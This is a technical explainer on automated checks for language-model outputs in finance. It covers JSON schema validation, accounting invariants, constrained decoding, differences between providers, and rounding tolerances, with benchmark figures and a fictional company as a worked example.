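# Automated checks on structured language-model outputs: JSON schemas, SQL results and citations, with their limits in finance

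## What deterministic checks can and cannot decide

Large language models now produce a lot of output that other programs read, such as data records copied from invoices or annual reports, queries in SQL (the standard database query language), and statements with citations. Records usually come as JSON, a text format that lists named fields and their values. Often nobody reviews this output before it enters a ledger or a valuation model, so a wrong figure can affect many later calculations.

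A deterministic check is a program that returns the same result whenever it receives the same output and evidence. It can test whether a record has the required fields, whether a total equals the sum of its parts, or whether a quoted sentence appears in the cited document. These checks take little compute, anyone can rerun them, and a failure shows which rule was broken. They can still be wrong, however, and a check that passes an incorrect record will pass it every time it is rerun.

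### Well-formed and wrong

Language models are much better at the form of a record than at its content. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Correct spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns it easily. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and if the training text never mentions it, the model cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthdays. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training does not fix this, because most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never lowers the score. In a JSON record, the brackets and field names are like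 spelling, but one company's expenses in one year are more like a birthday, and a required number field does not let the model answer "I don't know".

The argument applies less well when the source document is in the prompt, since the model doesn't need to recall the figure, but errors still occur. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields, types and permitted values a record must have. On the text records, GPT-5.4 returned schema-valid output 99.97 percent of the time, but only 48.6 percent of its records were right in every field. GLM-4.7 did best on individual values, with 83.0 percent correct. The scoring was strict, counting "USA" for "United States" as an error, and the testers switched reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it. But some answers were plainly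 wrong, such as when a meeting transcript gave a product's target market as 15 to 35 years and a model returned "25 to 35".

Enforcing the format does little to prevent wrong answers. Many providers offer constrained decoding, which *ClaimDB* (2026) describes as blocking every next token that would break the schema. It therefore guarantees only that the output fits the schema. Asking the model to try again after a parsing failure helps with broken JSON but, as *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out, does not fix a wrong answer in valid form. Google's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns developers to plan for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

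### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that every correct output must satisfy. Accounting has many invariants. For example, assets equal liabilities plus equity, and a total equals the sum of its parts.

Take a fictional company, Northfield. In its fiscal year 2025 (FY2025) it spent 287.1 million dollars on selling and administration and 125.5 million on research and development, so its operating expenses came to 412.6 million. A correct record looks like this:

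```json
{
  "company": "Northfield",
  "fiscal_year": 2025,
  "unit": "USD millions",
  "selling_and_admin": 287.1,
  "research_and_development": 125.5,
  "operating_expenses": 412.6
}
```

The invariant is that the two parts add up to the total. Like any invariant, it is a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. A record that breaks it contains an error, but a record that satisfies it can still be wrong. For example, the figures 287.1, 125.5 and 412.6 satisfy it, and so do 1, 1 and 2.

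How much can such a rule miss? Zhou and Snyder (2026), in *TableVision*, work this out for scanned election registers, where each column of votes ends in a printed total. Write *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on for the errors in the entries, and *e*ₜ for the error in the total. When the register's own arithmetic is sound and no row is missing, the column passes exactly when

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ = *e*ₜ.

A single wrong number always fails a check that the parts add up to the total. Two errors that cancel pass, and so does any reshuffling of the parts. If a model copies Northfield's FY2024 figures, 276.0 + 122.2 = 398.2, and labels them FY2025, all three amounts are wrong but the check passes, because the errors in the parts (−11.1 and −3.3) add up to the error in the total (−14.4).

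A sum check can still be very strong in practice. Of the accepted column sums, Zhou and Snyder could compare 934 with official returns, and 933 matched. Scattered misreadings of digits rarely cancel out. But a sum check misses figures that were all copied from the wrong year, because last year's accounts also add up. A similar error occurred in the election registers, where a thick printed line shifted the column grid and put one candidate's votes under another's name without changing the sums. A separate limit on the width of printed lines caught this error.

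A broken invariant also doesn't show where the error is. If Northfield's record gives the total as 421.6, any of the three amounts could be wrong, and the model may have faithfully copied a misprint. Of the 2,201 columns that Zhou and Snyder tested, 159 failed to reconcile. In 118 of those, two readers confirmed that every figure matched the page, so the book's own arithmetic was wrong.

The rule must also be a real invariant for a failed check to prove an error. *Definitions*, a page on the European Commission's statistics portal (Morente-Oria, 2025), states the general principle that passing does not guarantee that data are correct, while failing guarantees that they are incorrect. It then separates hard rules, which must hold for logical or mathematical reasons, from soft ones, such as a warning that a value looks high compared with past data. The guarantee applies only to hard rules,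 so a value that breaks a soft rule is worth rechecking but may be correct.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) shows that a program raises false alarms when its rules include relationships that correct accounts need not satisfy. Panda took the accounts of 43 large American companies, planted one error at a time, and checked the results with a program that applied 15 accounting rules. At its strictest setting, the program detected 52.8 percent of 1,942 planted errors and flagged none of the clean accounts, which Panda had built to satisfy those 15 rules. Detection at that setting depended on whether a rule covered the altered field, and the size of the error hardly mattered. When Panda widened the set to 30 relationships, the program detected every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. One of the added rules equated capital expenditure with cash from investing, a category that also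 includes acquisitions and sales of investments. That equation is false for many healthy companies, so violating it does not prove that the accounts contain an error.

### Five questions in order

Checks on a model's output answer five questions, and each presupposes the one before:

1. Does the output parse, meaning that a program can read it as JSON at all?
2. Does it have the right shape, with the fields, types and permitted values that the schema prescribes?
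3. Are its values consistent with each other?
4. Do they match a source?
5. Do they answer what was asked?

Three wrong records for Northfield, all labelled FY2025, get different distances down the list.

| Record | Parts | Total | Parses | Right shape | Values agree | Matches the FY2025 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 287.1 and 125.5 | 412.6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total given as text | 287.1 and 125.5 | "412.6" | yes | no | not reached | not reached |
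| Total with two digits swapped | 287.1 and 125.5 | 421.6 | yes | yes | no | not reached |
| FY2024 figures | 276.0 and 122.2 | 398.2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The quotation marks around "412.6" make it text instead of a number. The amount is right, but a later program may be unable to add it to other numbers. This is the least worrying of the three because a schema check always finds it. The FY2024 record is the dangerous one because it parses, fits the schema and its figures add up.

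National statistical offices have long arranged their checks in a similar order. *Validation levels* (Morente-Oria, 2025) lists them from first to last: file format, consistency within a dataset (total inhabitants equal men plus women), and comparisons with other datasets, other sources and, finally, data held by other organisations. No level tests whether the data answer the question, presumably because the office has settled what each column means before anyone fills it in. With a language model, those meanings are often decided anew for each request.

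The five questions differ in how much a program can decide on its own. It can check whether the output parses without human input, because the grammar of JSON is fixed. For shape and consistency, a person has to write the schema and the rules once, and the program can then apply them to any number of records.

To check a figure against a source, someone or something must first specify which number in which document the figure stands for: the company, the item, the period and the unit. This link is called the binding, and if it is imprecise, the check can accept a wrong figure. Annual reports normally print last year's figures beside this year's, so a program that only searches Northfield's FY2025 report for 398.2 will find it. With a precise binding, comparison with the source can expose errors that arithmetic cannot. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system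 for checking financial answers, describes a model that put Texas Instruments' total current assets for FY2025 at 8,946 million dollars. Four items in the filing add up to exactly that, but the company's filed accounts also list inventories of 4,804 million, which bring the true total to 13,750 million.

In FinVerify, a language model proposes the bindings and gives a word-for-word quotation for each number. Fixed code then rejects any quotation that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number. This catches invented quotations, but a real quotation with the wrong year attached can still pass, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

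A program cannot check whether an output answers the question until a person or a model has stated what the request means. Suppose someone asks how much Northfield's operating expenses grew in FY2025. The correct record, 412.6, matches the accounts but doesn't give the growth, which was 14.4 million dollars, or 3.6 percent. Real cases are often harder to judge. Guan and colleagues cite an agent (a model that works through a task in several steps using tools) that had to judge how significant one division of Caterpillar was. It reported 19.1 percent, the division's share of total company revenue. The expected answer was 17.5 percent, its share of the revenue of all reportable segments. Both percentages are calculated correctly from real figures, so a program can reject the first only if someone has specified which revenue total to use.

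A program can check whether a record captures the intended meaning once someone has written down the correct record. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) wrote 300 restaurant orders and specified the correct record for each by hand. When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, one model returned a schema-valid order for two with avocado. The strongest of the four models tested always returned schema-valid records but got only 81 to 83 percent of the orders fully right. Li's program could detect these errors by comparing each output with the correct record, which nobody writes down in advance in a working restaurant.

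For finance, the later questions seem to matter most. Guan and colleagues sorted 190 wrong answers by financial agents according to the earliest cause of the error. In 145, the evidence was missing, was wrong or did not support the answer, and in 32 the definition, method or interpretation was wrong. Only two were errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. A language model assigned each label in a single call and no person reviewed the labels, so the exact split is uncertain, but the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of cases were mislabelled.

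### Verdicts and how to score them

A checker can return one of three verdicts. In FinVerify, *accept* means that every check that applies has passed, and *reject* means that at least one has proved a violation. *Abstain* means that no check has proved a violation but the evidence for some required check is missing. The third verdict matters because failing to find a source for a number does not prove the number false. Northfield's FY2024 record could receive any of the three. A checker that tests only consistency accepts it, one that requires a source but has none abstains, and one that has the FY2025 accounts, properly bound, rejects it.

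Two kinds of mistake are possible. A false accept is a wrong output that the check passes, and a false reject is a correct output that the check refuses. The first puts a bad number into use; the second usually costs somebody's time. Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify on 357 answers by financial agents, and their counts work out as follows:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
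| Correct answers | 69 | 65 (false rejects) | 33 | 167 |
| Wrong answers | 21 (false accepts) | 135 | 34 | 190 |
| All | 90 | 200 | 67 | 357 |

Accepted-claim precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, which for FinVerify is 69 / 90, or 76.7 percent. Coverage is the share of outputs on which the checker decides instead of abstaining, which is (357 − 67) / 357, or 81.2 percent. Accepting every output would have given a precision of 46.8 percent. An LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether each answer was correct, reached a precision of 56.4 percent. It accepted 120 wrong answers but rejected only 12 correct ones, while FinVerify rejected 65 correct ones. The comparison gives FinVerify an advantage because it could read tables from the companies' filings that the judge never received, and its designers had derived its error categories from these same wrong answers.

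Precision and coverage mean little on their own. A checker that accepts one safe output and abstains on the rest has perfect precision but is useless. High coverage can also be misleading, because it counts false rejections as decisions. FinVerify decided on 81.2 percent of the answers but accepted only 41 percent of the correct ones.

Precision also depends heavily on the share of wrong answers among those checked. FinVerify accepted 41 percent of the correct answers and 11 percent of the wrong ones. If those rates held for 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, it would accept about 372 correct answers and 11 wrong ones, a precision of 97 percent. Precision measured on one set of outputs is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless the share of wrong outputs in each is known.

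## Writing and enforcing a JSON schema

JSON Schema is a standard language for describing what a JSON record may contain. A schema is a JSON document, and a program called a validator compares a record with it and reports any violations. Validation checks whether the output has the right shape, which is the second of the five questions. A good schema also lets the model mark a figure as missing instead of inventing one.

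### A schema for the Northfield record

The first version of Northfield's record had three bare numbers and a free-text unit. The schema below splits the unit into a currency and a scale and stores each amount as text.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "company": {"type": "string"},
    "fiscal_year": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1990, "maximum": 2030},
    "currency": {"type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR", "JPY"]},
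    "scale": {"type": "string", "enum": ["ones", "thousands", "millions"]},
    "selling_and_admin": {"$ref": "#/$defs/amount"},
    "research_and_development": {"$ref": "#/$defs/amount"},
    "operating_expenses": {"$ref": "#/$defs/amount"}
  },
  "required": ["company", "fiscal_year", "currency", "scale",
    "selling_and_admin", "research_and_development", "operating_expenses"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
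  "$defs": {
    "amount": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "pattern": "^-?[0-9]+([.][0-9]+)?$",
      "description": "Digits as printed, without commas or symbols. Costs are positive. Use null if the report gives no figure."
    }
  }
}
```

The `$defs` part holds one definition that all three amounts share. The pattern allows an optional minus sign, some digits, and optionally a decimal point with more digits. Each keyword catches a different slip:

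| Wrong output | Keyword that catches it |
|---|---|
| `"fiscal_year": "FY2025"` | `type` |
| `"fiscal_year": 20025` | `maximum` |
| `"currency": "dollars"` | `enum` |
| `"operating_expenses": "$412.6M"` | `pattern` |
| no `scale` field | `required` |
| an invented `net_income` field | `additionalProperties` |

This schema requires quotation marks around 412.6, whereas the rule for the earlier record required the bare number. Either rule works if the programs that read the record follow it too.

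The value `null` means that the report gives no figure. It differs from "0", which means that the company spent nothing, and from a missing field, which could mean that the model left it out by mistake. OpenAI's guide to structured outputs likewise requires every field and lets a field that may be empty accept `null`. OpenAI warns that a model will try to fill the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, and may invent values to do so. The instructions should therefore state when to use `null`, as the description of the amounts does here.

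An enumerated field that can be null needs `null` in its list of values as well as in its type. In one of OpenAI's examples, the type of a temperature unit field allows `null` but the list contains only "F" and "C", so a standard validator would reject a null unit.

Strict rules can also reject good answers. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter. When asked for an identifier for a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which renders the name faithfully but breaks the rule. Northfield's schema would similarly reject correct output for a Swiss company that reports in francs until someone adds CHF to the list of allowed currencies.

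Some rules do not fit in this schema and need separate code. The `minimum` keyword applies only to numbers, and the amounts are text, so separate code has to check their range. It also has to check that the parts add up to the total.

### Money, scale and sign

Amounts are text here because most programs store JSON numbers in binary floating point, which cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, 412.6 − 398.2, the growth in Northfield's expenses, comes out as 14.400000000000034, so a check that the growth equals 14.4 would reject a correct answer. A small tolerance avoids this, but someone has to choose it, and it may hide small real differences. Floating point is still a common default. Google describes its `number` type as floating-point, and the invoice example in Anthropic's guide to structured outputs stores prices that way.

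Decimal text and integer minor units both represent amounts exactly. Minor units count a currency's smallest unit, so 412.6 million dollars becomes 41,260,000,000 cents. They suit payments, where the source already gives cents. They work poorly for annual reports, because the model would have to move the decimal point eight places, and the result would suggest a precision the report doesn't have. The number of decimal places also depends on the currency, since the yen has no minor unit in use and the Kuwaiti dinar divides into 1,000 fils.

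When the schema defines a figure as decimal text, the model copies "412.6" as printed, and fixed code converts it using decimal arithmetic. Keeping the printed characters also makes the figure easier to find in the report later.

The scale needs its own field because reports print amounts in thousands or millions and usually state which only once, at the top of a table. The sign needs a convention because accounts often print a cost as a positive number in one table and in parentheses in another. The schema above stores costs as positive numbers and reserves the minus sign for unusual cases, such as the reversal of an earlier charge. A validator cannot check whether the model recorded the right scale or followed the sign convention. If the model writes "thousands" instead of "millions", all three amounts are a thousand times too small, but the record is schema-valid and the parts still add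 up.

### Validate and retry

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to put it in the prompt, run a validator on the answer and send any errors back to the model. Suppose the model gives total operating expenses as "$412.6M". The validator reports that `operating_expenses` does not match the pattern, the program adds this error to the conversation, and the model tries again. The program stops after a fixed number of attempts. This method works with any model and can enforce any rule that someone can write as code.

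It depends on the model following the schema most of the time, and older models often didn't. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 schemas from public code for *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, many of them long and deeply nested. On a sample of tasks using these schemas, GPT-4o gave a correct output 65 percent of the time, and 8 percent of its outputs did not parse. Three small open models were correct 31 to 47 percent of the time.

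Verma tested the retry loop in August 2026 on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each run had three steps (identifying the entities, gathering facts and answering the question), each with its own schema and up to three retries. The questions came from two public sets, HotpotQA (general knowledge) and FinanceBench (company filings). Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2 percent failed, but Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Excluding that model, the failure rate was 9.3 percent.

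| Model | Failed attempts | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | JSON inside a code fence |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | JSON inside a code fence |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | the schema itself instead of a record |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | text too long |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | pattern not matched |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | pattern not matched |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | text too long |
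| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | pattern not matched |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | pattern not matched |

The last four models in the table, excluding GPT-4o-mini, had only 9 to 14 failures each, so their most common failure is uncertain. Three models answered only the HotpotQA questions. Even so, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini failed at similar rates for three different reasons, each of which needs a different repair.

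A code fence is the pair of triple backticks that marks code in a chat window. The prompt forbade fences, but they caused 681 of the failures because a strict parser cannot read past them. When Verma removed the fences, only 327 of the 681 records passed. Nearly all the others contained a text over its length limit. The first error message had covered only the parsing problem, so the model received the length error a round later, with fewer attempts left. Haiku used up all its attempts 24 times, and each time the last error was a text over its length limit. Verma suggests removing the fence first and sending back the errors found inside it, but did not test whether this helps.

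Many of the length failures came from schema limits that were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because a text was too long, often by only a few words. One field had a limit of 250 characters, and the texts that exceeded it had 251 to 315. When Verma validated the same stored outputs against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10. It is therefore worth measuring how long answers usually are before setting a limit, unless a later program needs the shorter text.

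With retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps. Verma checked only whether the outputs fitted the schema, not whether the answers were right.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents errors of shape while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a symbol, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. JSON Schema (2025), the project behind the standard, published an account of the method by .txt, a company that sells it. Software first turns the schema into a representation of every valid record. At each step it works out which tokens could still lead to one, and removes all the others before the model picks. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for an allowed token *t*, its new probability is

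*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / (the sum of *p* over all allowed tokens),

and every forbidden token gets zero.

Suppose a company's report gives no figure for research and development, and the model has just written `"research_and_development":`. The table compares Northfield's schema with a version that accepts only text, using made-up probabilities for four candidate tokens.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Text or `null` allowed | Only text allowed |
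|---|---|---|---|
| `null` | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0 |
| `not` | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| `"` (opens a text) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| `125` | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the allowed tokens had a combined probability of 0.80, so the probability of `null` rises from 0.72 to 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. In the last column, only the quotation mark is allowed, and the pattern allows only a number after it, so the model has to invent one. A schema with no value for "not reported" can therefore make a model always invent a figure it would usually have left out.

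Masking also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two allowed tokens unchanged. If the model assigns this year's 412 three times the probability of last year's 398, that ratio is the same after masking, because both are valid starts to an amount.

Some schema rules are much harder to compile than others. Types, enumerations and simple patterns need only a small state machine, which tracks the position in the pattern. Nested objects need a stack to record which brackets are still open. The hardest rules depend on what the model has already written, such as a rule that no two items in a list may be equal, or that one field is required only if another is present. According to the .txt account in JSON Schema, this is why most products enforce only part of the standard.

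### What the providers leave to the developer

The three large providers publish lists of the keywords they can enforce, and in the second half of 2026 the lists differed.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of a number | yes | no | yes |
| Text pattern | yes | simple patterns | not listed |
| Length of a list | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 | minimum and maximum |
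| Optional fields | none, all are required | up to 24 per request | yes |
| Extra fields | schema must forbid them | schema must forbid them | schema may allow them |

OpenAI's standard models support every keyword in Northfield's schema, but its fine-tuned models do not support patterns or ranges. Anthropic's service would return an error because the schema sets a range for the fiscal year. Most of Anthropic's software development kits avoid this error by moving unsupported rules into the field descriptions, where the model can read them but nothing enforces them. Some kits then validate the answer against the original schema. Developers using Google's service have to check amounts against the schema's pattern after the model responds.

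Anthropic also limits each request to 16 fields with more than one possible type, because such fields make the grammar grow very quickly. Every amount that may be `null` counts toward this limit. Northfield's record has three such amounts, but a full income statement could have more than 16. The developer can then split the record across several requests, or store the amounts as strings and use an empty string to mean "not reported".

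Even a supported schema does not guarantee a complete record. If the answer reaches its maximum length, the model stops and leaves the JSON incomplete. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which hosts models from several companies, warns that this happens even with structured outputs switched on. In Verma's data, one attempt by Claude Sonnet 5 used all 4,096 permitted tokens and returned nothing.

A model may also refuse a request on safety grounds. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason, but the response still has the normal success code, so a program that checks only that code will treat the refusal as an answer. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalisation of enumerated values, and recommends ignoring case when comparing them.

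A program that uses constrained decoding should therefore first check why the model stopped, then run an ordinary validator with the full schema. Validation takes almost no compute and enforces any rules the provider had to leave out.

### Whether format rules make answers worse

According to Verma's summary, Tam and colleagues (2024) found that format restrictions made models reason worse, even when parsing errors were rare. One likely cause is the order of the fields. If the schema puts the answer first, the model has to answer before it can write out any working to base the answer on.

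Faults in the tools made this worse. Castillo found in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with constrained decoding than with free text. But Google's Python SDK did not keep the fields in the schema's order, so the model could give its answer before its reasoning. This defect was specific to one product, and Google announced better ordering in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025).

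OpenAI returns fields in the schema's order, while Anthropic moves all required fields ahead of the optional ones. With Anthropic, a required answer therefore comes before optional working, and making both fields required prevents this. Anthropic also advises against including a field for step-by-step reasoning, because such a field may cause a refusal, and recommends using the model's separate thinking instead. When that thinking comes before the JSON, the format no longer cuts it short, so the 2024 finding is less relevant.

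The mask itself can also push a model towards text that is valid but worse in meaning, as Park and colleagues (2024), whom Singh and colleagues cite, showed for simple versions of constrained decoding. The forced figure for research and development is an extreme case of this.

Newer measurements on filling in records show that enforcing the schema has little effect in either direction. Singh and colleagues ran three models on 115 meeting transcripts, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with the provider enforcing it as well. They measured value accuracy, the share of values that exactly match the reference answer, and gave a record that breaks the schema a score of zero. The last column shows the accuracy among valid records, which is value accuracy divided by the share of records that are valid.

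| Model | Valid records | Value accuracy | Accuracy among valid records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

Nearly all the gain for the two Gemini models came from more valid records, and the values inside valid records were about as accurate as before. Oddly, GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid records under enforcement. Singh and colleagues do not explain why, but they capped answers at 2,048 tokens, so truncation is one possible cause.

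Li's test with restaurant orders, described earlier, compared the same two methods on the same 300 orders for each of four open models.

| Model | Schema-valid | Order fully right | Unsafe order accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
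| Gemma 2 2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

Because both methods were tested on the same orders, Li could use McNemar's test, which counts only the orders that one method got right and the other got wrong. For Gemma there were six, and the enforced schema got all of them right. If the two methods were equally good, all six would favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This was the only significant change in the share of fully correct orders, and a share of 2 percent is still useless in practice. For GPT-OSS the measured loss was 1.7 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.7.

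An unsafe order is one the model should have rejected or asked about, such as a dish containing something the customer is allergic to. Enforcing the schema significantly reduced unsafe orders for Llama and Gemma, but many remained. The schema had statuses for rejecting an order and for asking the customer a question, yet Gemma still accepted satay noodles for someone who had mentioned a peanut allergy. Similarly, a `null` option in a financial record helps only when the model uses it.

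Neither experiment tested long chains of reasoning. For copying figures out of documents, though, enforcing the schema shows little sign of doing harm and usually produces more usable records.

### How far valid records are from true ones

The Structured Output Benchmark by Singh and colleagues is the broadest measurement of this gap. It includes the 5,000 text records, 209 records from scanned or complex documents, and the 115 from meetings. All models received the documents and meetings as text, so mistakes in reading images or recognising speech do not explain the results.

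| Source | Best value accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.0% | GLM-4.7 |
| Documents | 67.2% | Gemma 4 31B |
| Meetings | 23.7% | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The meeting result understates the model's performance, partly because only exact matches count. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46.4 percent on the meetings under a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words. About 14 percent of its meeting records also scored zero because they broke the schema. The transcripts were also long, averaging about 7,400 tokens, compared with about 900 for the text records. Exact matching is a fairer test for short figures such as Northfield's, since 421.6 can't be a correct rewording of 412.6.

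The benchmark's makers work for JigsawStack, which has a commercial interest in the results because its own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, is among the 21 ranked. The company chose the tasks and the scoring, though the model's sixth place does not suggest favoritism. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted some of the reference answers, which people then edited, and this may have improved its ranking.

Reference answers can be wrong, in which case a model that gives the true value loses a point. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, found wrong answers in public benchmarks for financial news, lease contracts and personal data. In the financial benchmark, the reference answers also included an item for some texts but omitted equivalent items for others. Goh and Mueller give no error rates, and they work for Cleanlab, whose software flagged the errors,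 so the size of the problem remains unclear. They did not examine the benchmark of Singh and colleagues, who estimate from samples that about 3 percent of their text records still had errors after review. That is far too few to explain why the best model got only 52.6 percent of those records entirely right.

The gap also remained after Goh and Mueller corrected the financial benchmark and reduced it to seven fields. GPT-5, the best of five models on it, got 94.9 percent of the fields right but only 70 percent of the records. Independent errors across the seven fields would produce about the same result, since 0.949⁷ is 0.69. Longer records need much higher accuracy in each field. With 30 fields, each right 99 percent of the time, only about 74 percent of records would be fully correct.

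## Checking values with cross-field rules, check digits and accounting identities

A schema-valid record can still have dates in the wrong order, parts that do not add up to their total, or an identifier that isn't assigned to anyone. After schema validation, ordinary code looks for these faults by comparing fields with each other and some fields with reference lists that an outside body maintains.

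### Rules between fields

Most of these rules are of five kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | Error that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Date order | A reporting period ends after it starts | Two wrong dates in the right order |
| Sum of parts | The two expenses add up to the total | Errors that cancel |
| Sign | Costs are positive | A wrong amount with the right sign |
| Permitted combination | A trade on an exchange has a security code | A permitted but wrong pair |
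| Lookup | The code appears in the official register | A real code for something else |

Date rules are easy to make too strict. Many American retailers end their fiscal year on the same weekday every year, so the year lasts 364 or 371 days. A rule that requires 365 or 366 days would reject their correct records. A safer rule requires only that the period ends after it starts, and gives a warning if its length is unusual.

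Sign errors often show up in the sums. Suppose a model reads Northfield's selling and administration expenses from a table that prints costs in parentheses, and records −287.1. The parts add up to −161.6 instead of 412.6, and the gap of 574.2 is twice the amount with the wrong sign. But if the model takes all three amounts from that table, it gets −287.1 − 125.5 = −412.6, which passes the sum check. A separate rule that costs are positive catches this, though only as a warning, since a few costs really are negative. Comparing absolute values would miss both errors.

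Regulatory reports often allow only certain combinations of field values. According to a summary published by Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the European rules for reporting derivatives trades require an ISIN (International Securities Identification Number, a 12-character code for a share, bond or other security) if the trade took place on a trading venue in the EU. The ISIN is optional if the trade took place with a systematic internaliser, a firm that trades with clients on its own account, and the field must be blank in all other cases. A schema can make the field required or optional, but here the right choice depends on the type of venue identified by a code in another field, so the program also needs a list of venues.

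Some rules combine several kinds of check. One regulator's rule, reproduced in Bricknode's *Information from FSA*, applies to the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for companies and other bodies that take part in financial transactions. The LEI must have an accepted status in the reference data and must have been first registered no later than the trade. If its status was "Lapsed" on the day of the trade, the program looks it up again in the data for the day of submission. The result therefore depends on which day's data the program reads, so anyone who wants to reproduce it later has to keep that version of the data.

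A failed lookup doesn't always mean the code is wrong, because the register may not have been updated yet. When a European transaction report names a security that is missing from the reference data, the authorities wait up to seven calendar days for the data before they reject the report, according to Mondaq. Even after a rejection, the firm may have reported correctly, and it may need to ask the trading venue about the security.

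### How much rounding to allow

Correct figures often don't add up exactly after rounding. XBRL International, which maintains the machine-readable XBRL format in which companies file accounts, gives an example from a balance sheet in *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022).

| | Exact amount | Rounded to 0.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | €12,141,123 | €12.1m |
| Cash | €45,441,321 | €45.4m |
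| Current assets | €57,582,444 | €57.6m |

The rounded parts add up to 57.5, not 57.6. Under the older XBRL rule this counted as an inconsistency, although nobody had made a mistake.

The newer rule treats each printed figure as a range. Northfield's 287.1 could stand for anything from 287.05 to 287.15, and its 125.5 for anything from 125.45 to 125.55. Their sum therefore lies between 412.50 and 412.70. The check passes if this range overlaps the range of the printed total, so a printed total of 412.5, 412.6 or 412.7 passes, while 412.4 or 412.8 fails.

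The same reasoning gives a general formula. If *u* is the rounding unit, each figure is off by at most *u*/2. With *n* parts and one total, the errors can add up to at most

(*n* + 1) × *u* / 2.

The largest possible gap therefore grows in proportion to the number of parts. The typical gap grows more slowly, because some figures round up and others round down. If the lost digits are independent and evenly spread, the gap's standard deviation is *u* × √((*n* + 1)/12) for two or more parts. The table shows these gaps in rounding units.

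| Parts | Largest gap allowed | Standard deviation | Correct sums that do not add up exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 45% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 59% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.3 | 70% |

A check that requires exact sums would therefore reject a quarter of correct two-part totals and most correct ten-part totals. But for 20 parts, the full allowance accepts a gap of 10 units, although correct sums hardly ever have a gap of more than 4. A program can reject any gap above the largest possible one and give a warning for gaps that are possible but very unlikely.

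Subtraction does not cancel rounding errors. Northfield's expenses grew by 14.4 according to the printed figures, but the true growth could be anywhere from 14.3 to 14.5.

Some companies truncate figures instead of rounding them to the nearest unit, which makes the allowance one-sided. If all the figures are positive, the printed total can exceed the sum of its *n* printed parts by up to *n* − 1 units but can never be below it, because each part has lost less than one unit. XBRL International therefore lets users choose either method and tells them to match the one used in the report.

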